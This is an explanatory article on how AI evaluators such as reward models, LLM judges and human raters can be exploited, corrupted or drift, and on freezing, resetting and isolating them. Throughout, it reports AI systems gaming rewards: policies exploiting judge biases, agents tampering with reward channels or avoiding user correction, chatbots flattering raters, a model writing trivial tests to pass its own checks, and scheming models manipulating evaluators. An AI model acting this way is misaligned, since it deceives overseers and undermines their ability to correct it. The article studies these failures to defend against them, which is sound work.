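# Freezing, resetting and isolating evaluators to prevent lasting corruption

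## What an evaluator remembers, and the difference between fooling it and changing it

Evaluators score an AI system's outputs while developers train or test it. An evaluator can be a neural network built for the job, a language model following grading instructions, an ordinary program or a person. Some evaluators change in response to the outputs they score. A person who reads a thousand chatbot answers gets used to the way chatbots write, and a scoring network changes each time its owners retrain it. These changes can help an evaluator catch tricks it used to miss, but they can also make it worse at its job, and the damage may outlast the outputs that caused it. The main ways to limit that damage are freezing the evaluator, resetting it, and isolating it from the system under test.

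### The training loop

Researchers call the AI model being trained the policy. The policy produces an output, the evaluator scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After enough trial and error, it heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm. The thermostat cannot alter the rule that awards the point. In chatbot training, no simple rule can determine whether an answer is helpful, so developers replace the fixed rule with a learned model of human preferences.

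That learned model, the reward model, is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns to score the preferred one higher. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 to train the policy against it, by Lambert's count.

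An LLM judge is a language model that reads an output along with grading material, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and writes a verdict. It is easy to set up because it needs no preference data of its own. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind that runs code, searches the web or opens files before it decides, and collects its findings along the way. Developers use LLM judges to compare finished models and to supply the reward during training.

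Human raters are the oldest kind of evaluator, and their judgment has long been the standard for checking the others. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. In preference training, they mostly influence the policy indirectly, through a reward model trained on their choices.

All of these evaluators stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between an output's true value and its score the proxy gap. In their account, reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy toward outputs that raise the score and lower the true value. For agents that use tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as getting a high reward through a weakness in the evaluation while leaving the task undone. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms under the term,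 from flattering a learned reward model to tampering with the environment where the tests run, and advises against combining them into one rate.

An evaluator's errors do more damage in an optimisation loop than in a single test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case where one inverted label made an agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like mistakes. In a single test, the bug would have lowered the agent's score. But an automatic optimiser was rewriting the agent's prompt to agree with the grader, so it deleted the tax rules.

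### Evaluator state

Reward hacking as a term leaves open whether the evaluator itself has changed. To settle that, one has to say what an evaluator carries from one judgment to the next. Call this its state, *s*. For an item *x* the verdict is

*v* = *f*(*x*, *s*),

and after the item the state becomes *g*(*s*, *x*). A stateless evaluator has *g*(*s*, *x*) = *s* for every item, so the thousandth output meets the same evaluator as the first. Many evaluators give slightly different verdicts on repeated readings, in which case *f* stands for a distribution of verdicts.

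A teacher who marks on a curve is a simple stateful evaluator. The state is the average quality of the essays so far, which shifts with each new essay. The verdict is how far an essay is above or below that average. An essay worth 6 scores +1 after a weak batch that averages 5, and −1 after a strong batch that averages 7.

An evaluator's state can be stored in several places, some of which last much longer than others. A model's context window, the text it can see during one session, disappears when the session ends. Notes that a judge writes to a file last until someone deletes them. Past cases in a searchable store last as long as the store does, but a case affects a judgment only when the search returns it. You et al. find that most tool-using judges keep only a short buffer while they work on a case, and that few carry experience over to later cases. Only what carries over counts as evaluator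 state, because a buffer that disappears when the case ends cannot affect the next one.

An evaluator's weights persist across sessions until its owners retrain or replace it. The pool of training labels can last longer, since developers may reuse it to train the next reward model. The policy can influence this pool because raters usually compare answers sampled from the policy itself. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows that a bias in those answers can pass into the preference data and then into the reward model.

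A person's beliefs and habits have no fixed lifetime, and nobody can restore them to an earlier version. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a rater's condition at the time of labelling could shift the labels, then the reward model, then the policy. Averaging over many raters tends to cancel independent errors, but it doesn't remove a shift that most raters share, and the reward model fits that shift as though it were a real preference.

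### Exploitation, corruption and drift

Suppose an essay grader gives confident prose one point too many. If a hesitant essay and a confident essay both deserve a 6, the grader gives the hesitant one a 6 and the confident one a 7.

In one version of the story, a policy trains against a grader that never changes. The share of confident essays rises from one in five to nine in ten, and the average excess score rises from 0.2 points to 0.9. The grader would still give the original pair 6 and 7. This is exploitation, meaning the policy gains from an error the evaluator already had. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) documents this pattern in small models, where a frozen judge accepted more answers while true accuracy stayed flat or fell.

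In the other version, the owners retrain the grader on its own past grades, and after a few rounds it gives the same pair 6 and 8. Nine in ten essays are now confident, so grades are on average 1.8 points too high. Half of that comes from the old error applied to a new mix of essays. The other half comes from a change in the grader and is corruption, meaning that the evaluator's state has changed so that its later judgments are worse. Replacing the policy restores fair grades in the first version, but in the second the grader would keep giving inflated grades to a completely new policy or a human student.

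The flaw in the example exists in real reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, and all of them preferred a flat wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge in front of it. Hedging a correct answer cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that reward models favoured higher stated confidence whether the answer was good or bad. Recent LLM judges do better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), three judges picked the right answer in 92% to 99% of cases even when the wrong answer was made to sound certain and the right one doubtful. However, those questions had clear factual answers, which essays seldom have.

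Retraining a grader on its past grades increases its bias only if something in the process amplifies it. A new grader that reproduced the old grades perfectly would give the same one-point bonus, not a larger one. The bias could grow if, for example, the owners stored only a pass or fail for each essay, in a pool where the essays differ more in tone than in substance. Tone would then predict a pass better than substance does, and the next grader might rely on it more.

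The experiments fit this reading. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own output mostly failed to amplify a trait. The worrying exception was continual preference training, where each round rewards the trait again and the pressure compounds. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that supply their own rewards, so the policy and evaluator are one network. These models tended to over-reward their confident mistakes, which reinforced the error. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which retrains a reward model on labels it generates itself, identifies the spread of labelling errors between rounds as a main difficulty. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) avoided the problem by using labels from a fixed earlier checkpoint. Training stayed stable, and the model performed about as well as it did with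 labels from the evolving model.

Drift is the wider term, covering any change in an evaluator's standards over time, whether or not anything was optimising for it. A vendor may replace the model behind a judge without notice, or a colleague may tighten the grading prompt. Even if the new standard is better, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out. If the average essay grade rises from 7 to 8 over a year, the essays may have improved or the grader may have become more lenient.

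*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these two explanations with anchor items, a fixed set of human-labelled outputs that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the anchor items stay the same, a change in their grades means the judge has changed. The monitor correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs in which one Gemini model silently replaced another. The check needs proper statistics, though, because a common routine of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new observation raised false alarms on 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

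The original pair of essays can serve as anchors for the grader. If it still gives them 6 and 7, any trouble is exploitation. If it gives them 6 and 8, the grader has changed for the worse, because the human mark for both essays is 6.

### Testing for statelessness

Anchor items show that an evaluator has changed, but not whether the items it judged caused the change. A direct test is to vary what the evaluator judges before a given item. If the evaluator is stateless, that item will get the same distribution of verdicts regardless of what came before it.

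In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) ran essentially this test on twelve language models. Each item appeared in a clean conversation and again after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were either 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The verdicts shifted slightly with the history. Temkit ran each condition ten times, which matters because a model's verdict on a borderline item varies even when the history is the same. Ten runs are still few. For an item that splits evenly, the standard error of the "yes" rate is about 16 percentage points, so a small shift becomes visible only across many items.

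A pass covers only the histories that the tester tried. It doesn't rule out a vendor's silent update, which changes the evaluator's state from outside rather than through *g*. An evaluator can also store a great deal, never use it, and still pass, which is reasonable because what it stored altered no verdict. Human raters need a different design because a person who sees an essay twice may remember it. The tester can assign raters at random to different histories and compare the groups on the same new items.

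An evaluator described as "frozen" or "fresh" can still carry state. For example, a judge with frozen weights that grades a hundred essays in one long conversation is stateful, because *s* includes both the weights and the conversation, and *g* adds every essay and verdict to the conversation. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts interaction history as part of the context a judge may work from, even though the judge's parameters stay fixed while it grades.

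The reverse case is a judge that opens a new session for every essay but begins by reading a shared notes file. If someone wrote the file once and locked it, the notes are just more instructions, and the judge is stateless. But if each session adds its own remarks, earlier essays can affect how the judge grades later ones. A tester who runs the judge with an empty file will miss this, so the test has to run on the whole working system, including the notes.

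Records of past decisions can act in the same way. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment where every decision was a new model call with a written policy, one request and a few similar past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six tries with no past cases, in none of six when three similar cases were labelled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve". When a search engine chose the cases from a store, flipping the stored labels moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points toward the new labels.

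Yao and colleagues selected close calls, where a small influence matters most. Larger models resisted the labels, and the researchers detected no pull toward them in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. But the facts of past cases, with the labels removed, still shifted decisions in all six Claude and GPT models in the study, so deleting old verdicts from a store does not make it neutral.

### What each practice controls

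Five practices recur in evaluator design, and each affects only some of the places where state can persist. A frozen evaluator keeps its weights and instructions fixed for a stated period. Fresh-context grading opens a new session for each item. Rater rotation replaces or reassigns people on a schedule. Isolation, which includes sealed graders, restricts what the policy can change in the evaluator's machinery and what it can learn about the verdicts. A held-out judge is an evaluator whose scores never train or select the policy it measures.

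| Practice | State it controls | State it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | Weights and written instructions | Conversation history, notes and retrieved cases; the label pool, which can go on filling for the next version |
| Fresh-context grading | Conversation history | Weights; any notes or past cases that the new session loads; the label pool |
| Rater rotation | One person's beliefs and habits from long exposure to one system | Habits that the whole workforce shares; labels already in the pool |
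| Isolation | Files, notes and case stores that the policy could otherwise edit | Whatever the evaluator absorbs from the outputs it has to read |
| Held-out judge | None directly; it removes the training pressure on the judge's errors | All of the judge's own state, which can still drift; the state of the evaluator used in training |

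## When a system can steer what its evaluator learns

When an evaluator keeps learning while a policy trains against it, the policy can raise its score either by producing better outputs or by pushing the evaluator toward an easier standard. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when the second is possible. Their theory covers an idealised agent that learns what its reward is while pursuing it, and that knows how its actions affect what it will learn.

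### Reward learning as a process

Write a complete history of *n* actions and observations as *h*ₙ = *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂…*a*ₙ*o*ₙ. The observations include anything people tell the agent about its task. A reward function *R* gives each complete history a number. A reward-learning process *ρ* gives each candidate reward function a probability once the history is complete:

P(*R* | *h*ₙ, *ρ*).

For an evaluator, *ρ* is the rule that maps what it has seen to the standard it applies. The agent's score is the average of *R*(*h*ₙ) over the reward functions still possible under *ρ*. The history therefore determines both what the agent achieved and which standard it is judged by.

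Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. If the parent says "banker", the child adopts the reward function *R*_B, which gives a reward of 10. If the parent says "doctor", the child adopts *R*_D, which gives only 1 because success as a doctor is harder to achieve. The child's only action is to choose which parent to ask. The effect this choice can have depends on the prior *ξ*, the probability of each combination of answers the parents might give.

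| Prior | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ξ*₁: the parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| *ξ*₂: each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| *ξ*₃: the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

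A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is already a fact about the environment and the history serves only as evidence about that fact. In symbols, there must be some rule *η* that assigns reward functions to environments *μ*, such that for every history

P(*R* | *h*ₙ, *ρ*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) P(*μ* | *h*ₙ, *ξ*).

Under *ξ*₁, there are two possible worlds: one where both parents say "banker" and one where both say "doctor". Asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

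Unriggability is a weaker property that concerns averages. Let *e*_ρ(*h*ₙ) = Σ_R P(*R* | *h*ₙ, *ρ*) *R* be the expected reward function after a complete history. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history *h*ₘ, the sum

Σ_{hₙ} P(*h*ₙ | *h*ₘ, *π*, *ξ*) *e*_ρ(*h*ₙ)

is the same for every policy *π*. The agent then cannot shift the standard in any direction on average. This holds under *ξ*₂, because each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor".

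Yet *ξ*₂ leaves the child some influence. Suppose a fixed fact determined the right career in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of *R*_B while that world is still possible, so the fact would have to be *R*_B. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of *R*_D, so the fact would have to be *R*_D. It cannot be both, so the child's choice of parent must determine the right career.

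Under *ξ*₃ the child picks a career by picking a parent. An agent that can do this will even give up reward to steer the outcome. If it loses 1 point for asking the mother under either reward function, it still asks her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 points from asking her and only 1 from asking the father. Under either reward function alone, asking the father would have scored higher. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a guaranteed sacrifice under an unriggable process, but that every riggable process can produce one after some relabelling of its reward functions.

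Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. The chance that the reward favours white is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The definition depends only on how often each reward function comes up, so it misses a change in which side the agent plays under each one.

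Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the paper proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible environments, that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. The two lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the uninfluenceable process may contain reward functions that nobody would choose. For the independent parents of *ξ*₂, it assigns 1.5*R*_B − 0.5*R*_D to the world where both say "banker", which penalises success as a doctor. The learning process of the chess player that loses on purpose also has an uninfluenceable counterpart.

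### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change the past, so it can only find out what was written. If it is told to maximise whatever reward will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. The remedy is to tell it to maximise the reward someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

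Formally, the designer picks a fixed default policy *π* and defines the standard by the histories that *π* would have produced:

P(*R* | *η*_π, *μ*) = Σ_{hₙ} P(*h*ₙ | *π*, *μ*) P(*R* | *h*ₙ, *ρ*).

The paper tests this on a small grid. The agent starts with money to its north, worth 10 under *R*_B, and a stethoscope to its south, worth 1 under *R*_D. The father is one square west, the mother is two squares east, and each step costs 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, an even mix of the two reward functions applies. The default policy walks straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent acts on the answer she would give. Her answer counts as correct in this experiment.

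| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Score it expects | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
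| The same as each other, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip because its process gives credit only for an answer it has heard. In the second row, it avoids learning because one question would replace its half share in the banker's reward with the doctor's single point. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because its default policy also defines the right answer. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. The construction stops the agent from steering the standard, but the designer still has to choose a default that leads to a good standard.

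### Freezing is sufficient but not necessary

A frozen evaluator is trivially uninfluenceable because it applies the same reward function after every history.

An evaluator can keep learning and still be impossible for the policy to steer. Suppose the owners of an essay grader retrain it every month on essays by human writers, with marks from human teachers, and none of these people have seen the policy's work. The grader's standards may change a great deal, but nothing the policy writes affects them. The policy may even choose which questions to ask, as the child under *ξ*₁ does, if the answers are evidence about something already settled. Freezing an evaluator is therefore sufficient to stop a policy from steering it, but not necessary.

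Neither property makes the reward correct. The essay grader that overrates confident prose is uninfluenceable while it is frozen, but it still overrates confident prose. Similarly, two parents can agree on a career and both be wrong.

Uninfluenceable learning also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle a lot in advance and give up correcting the evaluator as new tricks appear.

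### Corrupted reward channels and feedback tampering

An evaluator can mislead a policy without learning anything. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward Ṙ(*s*) of a situation *s* from the reward the agent observes, R̂(*s*). A corruption function *C* links them:

R̂(*s*) = *C*ₛ(Ṙ(*s*)).

In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. Although the paper uses the word "corrupt", this is exploitation, because *C*ₛ is fixed. To describe an agent that hijacks its evaluator, the model can treat the time after the hijacking as a new situation with its own value of *C*ₛ.

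If nothing limits what *C* can be, no agent can do well. The paper measures failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Even when only a few situations are faulty, an agent that treats its score as evidence about the true reward, instead of as the target, can come close to the maximum regret. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each situation is the only source of evidence about itself, so nothing else can show that its observed reward is too high.

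Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most *q* situations produce false reports, more than 2*q* separate viewpoints guarantee a correct majority. A single viewpoint is enough if it is known to be safe. The agent's average regret then falls to zero over time. The guarantee suits faulty sensors, which fail in particular places, but it doesn't cover an error that every viewpoint shares.

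When cross-checking is impossible, the agent can use quantilisation, which means picking at random among the situations that score above some threshold. On a test grid with one faulty square, a standard learner observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned a true reward of 0.0092. The quantilising agents observed about the same reward but earned a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77. Quantilisation works only when good situations greatly outnumber faulty ones that look just as good.

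Feedback tampering is closer to corruption, because the agent interferes with how people train or update its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies it on a grid where the agent should collect diamonds but its initial reward function rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent itself change the rewards. An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses them to make both objects rewarding, then collects both.

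If the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, it gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. But if it also foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it will protect the one it has. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, in effect freezing its own evaluator with the error still in it. A variant that ignores how updates will affect its later behaviour neither avoids the user nor touches the payment squares, and ends up collecting diamonds.

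Another design treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it, which makes the learning process uninfluenceable. This agent goes to the user as soon as it can. Its remaining incentive is to get more information, which Everitt and colleagues note could lead it to interrogate the user by force. It may also dismiss a genuine correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The researchers work on incentives because they do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

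### People whose preferences change

The cases so far have had a correct standard for the evaluator to learn, even if only the designer's default defines it. When the evaluator is a person, an AI system may change what that person wants, and then it is unclear which version of the person should judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function *R*_θ that depends on the person's cognitive state *θ*, which includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions. Each action can change *θ* as well as the outside world, so *θ* fully qualifies as evaluator state.

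In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, the first two exposures cancel out, and from the third onward influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, because the first would want the system never to show him this material and the second would want it always to do so.

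The optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count, affects such influence. A system can't learn a manipulation that takes ten steps if only five count. A short horizon may also end before later rewards make up for an initial loss like Bob's −100. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that a long enough horizon makes the influence optimal if the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could.

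However, shortening the horizon does not always help, and no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will always serve clickbait, which gets a good rating at once but later reduces the user's trust. One with a longer horizon learns to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise and find a fault in each.

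| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores earlier objections, which gives influence an even freer hand |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
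| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with the AI barred from altering how their preferences develop | Often allows little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Still favours quick influence such as clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
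| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still move people away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Holding to a person's initial preferences seems similar to freezing an evaluator. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one, even if he later has doubts. Retraining the reward model may not help, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in will state them again. The objective can also push someone away from their starting point. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition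 makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 points per step by his later judgment. Freezing a reward model therefore protects the evaluator's standard but doesn't prevent the policy from changing the people whose preferences the model was supposed to represent.

These toy examples prove that such failures are possible, but don't show how common they are. They also assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change, which nobody does. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their case, since the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad, so developers have to govern it.

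### Planned, selected and accidental corruption

Most of these results describe optimal agents, which do whatever earns the most reward in the long run. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if rewiring the reward channel guarantees that every later reward exceeds any genuine one, the optimal policy rewires it at the first opportunity. The proof assumes that later rewards count towards what the agent maximises. Whether real training meets that condition depends on how it assigns credit.

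Suppose a chatbot flatters a rater. The flattery replaces useful content, which lowers the current answer's score by 0.2 points, but it also makes the rater more lenient, which raises the next answer's score by 1 point. If training treats each answer separately, the flattering answer scores lower than a plain one, and training discourages it. If training credits the first answer with both scores, flattery raises its total by 0.8 points, and training reinforces it. The rater becomes equally lenient in both cases, but training rewards the chatbot for causing this only in the second.

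In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show this kind of selection in a language model. They trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to write test cases for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests checked that they were valid and correct, but not that they covered the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code that followed. The model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but it scored poorly on better tests that it never saw. Because the tests were part of the evaluator, training had rewarded the model for making its own evaluator worse.

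A method called MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The resulting model earned less of the measured reward but did much better on the hidden tests. The MONA paper proves that, under this scheme, an agent has no incentive to control future states or rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, and the problem can return if the overseer's approval depends on how things turned out. The model also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

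Training a learner on a short horizon doesn't guarantee that it will ignore later rewards if another process selects among learners over a longer horizon. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a game where cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point on the next turn. They set the learners to maximize only the current turn's score, so the learners should never have cooperated. Simple learners behaved as expected. They then added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often cooperated, because those that had cooperated on earlier turns tended to score best when the outer loop compared them.

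Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without an outer loop. It tended to repeat its last action, so it credited the current act of cooperation with the benefit of the previous one. The relevant horizon is therefore that of the whole selection process, which may include developers. If they keep whichever version of a chatbot has the best ratings after a month, they could select for one that has made its raters more lenient, even if training scored every answer separately.

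Planned corruption is different because it depends on the policy's goals. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to do well. It notes that a model rewarded within episodes need not adopt reward as its goal, and might acquire goals that extend beyond the episode. Such a model could tamper with an evaluator for a later benefit that training would never reward. It might also aim to satisfy whatever reward process will be in use later, which would give it a reason to manipulate that process. Training on short episodes does not directly reward such plans, but it cannot rule them out in a model that already has longer-term goals.

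Corruption can also occur as a side effect, without being selected for. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in any topic it showed them, while those who disliked its choices drifted away. The users changed even when the recommender trained only on its immediate accuracy, because the researchers had built the effect into the simulation. Adding the outer loop sped up these changes and moved users' interests further overall. Comparing runs with and without the loop shows how much of the change was caused by selection.

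The same can happen to a human rater, who may come to find hesitant answers odd after months of reading confident ones. Training rewarded the confidence but not the change in the rater, so shortening the horizon would not prevent that change. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it.

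## Frozen reward models and judges

The simplest way to stop a policy from changing its evaluator is to freeze the evaluator before training starts. Freezing protects the frozen parts from corruption, but it also preserves every error they already contain, and the policy can find those errors at any point during training.

### What has to stay fixed, and for how long

An LLM judge's verdict depends on its prompt, rubric, sampling settings and surrounding code as well as its weights. In Wang's experiments on judge hacking, for example, the code cuts each solution to 1,500 characters before the judge answers "Yes" or "No". A formula fitted before training then turns the strength of the judge's preference for "Yes" into a reward. Changing the character limit or the formula would change the rewards even if the weights stayed the same. Li's realistic examples of judge drift included switching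 to a smaller model with the same prompt and keeping the same model but making the prompt stricter.

Teams often treat upgrading a judge's model as routine. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines a judge that ranks proposals, in which Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 while the prompts and score threshold stayed the same. The swap replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score, which left little basis for ranking them.

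Upgrades also don't move scores in a predictable direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in essay grading, and all five altered how severely the judge marked. A standard measure of agreement also changed clearly in four of the five cases, though the researchers had expected only severity to shift. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax model from M2 to M2.7.

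A team that wants comparable scores therefore has to pin an exact version of the judge throughout the comparison. If the vendor withdraws that version, the team can grade the same outputs with both the old judge and its replacement to measure how much the scoring has changed.

The period of freezing can be a whole training run or only part of one. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, use both arrangements to train language models for chemistry. In one task, the policy writes a description of a molecule. A second copy of the model acts as the judge, and the reward is how likely that copy is to reproduce the molecule from the description:

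*r*(*y*) = (1/*L*) Σᵢ log *p*_φ(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁…*x*ᵢ₋₁, *y*).

Here *x* is the molecule written as a string of *L* symbols, *y* is the description, and φ stands for the judge's weights. A vague description such as "a triglyceride" fits many molecules, so it gets a low reward.

The basic method starts with two identical copies of a model, a policy and a judge, and trains only the policy. In an iterative version, the copies swap roles after each phase, so the newly trained model becomes the next frozen judge. The policy's outputs cannot alter the judge during a phase, but what the policy learns carries over into the next phase's judge.

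### Reasons for freezing

Kong and colleagues froze the judge partly for efficiency and partly to keep the reward stable. If the judge changes during training, the same output may earn a high reward at first and a low one later, which makes it harder to attribute rewards to the right behaviour.

They also describe the frozen judge as a control variable. Because it stayed the same, they could attribute the gains to the policy adapting to the round-trip objective. If both copies had trained together, they might have settled on a private code in which a meaningless phrase stood for a particular molecule, earning a high reward for useless descriptions. However, the researchers did not train a version with a continuously updated judge, so their results show that freezing worked but not that updating the judge would have failed.

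Freezing also closes a route by which the policy's outputs could change the evaluator, which makes the standard uninfluenceable in the sense defined earlier. This protects only the frozen parts, not a growing conversation history.

### Fixed errors and a searching policy

The chemistry judge had a flaw that freezing could not remove. One of its tasks was retrosynthesis, working out the starting materials for a given product. A policy can copy the product as its answer, and the judge will then easily reproduce the product. Kong and colleagues blocked this shortcut with a rule that rewarded only correctly formatted chemical answers. Without the rule, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 32.3% to 15.7%.

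Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised policies against fixed reward models and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. As optimisation continued, the fixed models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Which error a policy finds first depends on both the policy and the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observe in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and succeeds 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step. A trick that appears in 0.3% of answers earns fewer than one, even if it always succeeds.

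The researchers tested this by planting known tricks at different rates in a small model and then training it on maths problems. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest product. In just six of them, it was also the trick that the judge accepted most often.

A judge's accuracy before training can be a misleading guide to how well it will resist exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges on the same starting policies, one with 97.9% accuracy before training and the other with 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the planted tricks more often. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the first trick the policy had exploited, but the policy began exploiting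 a different trick only 10 or 20 steps later than exploitation had begun in the original run.

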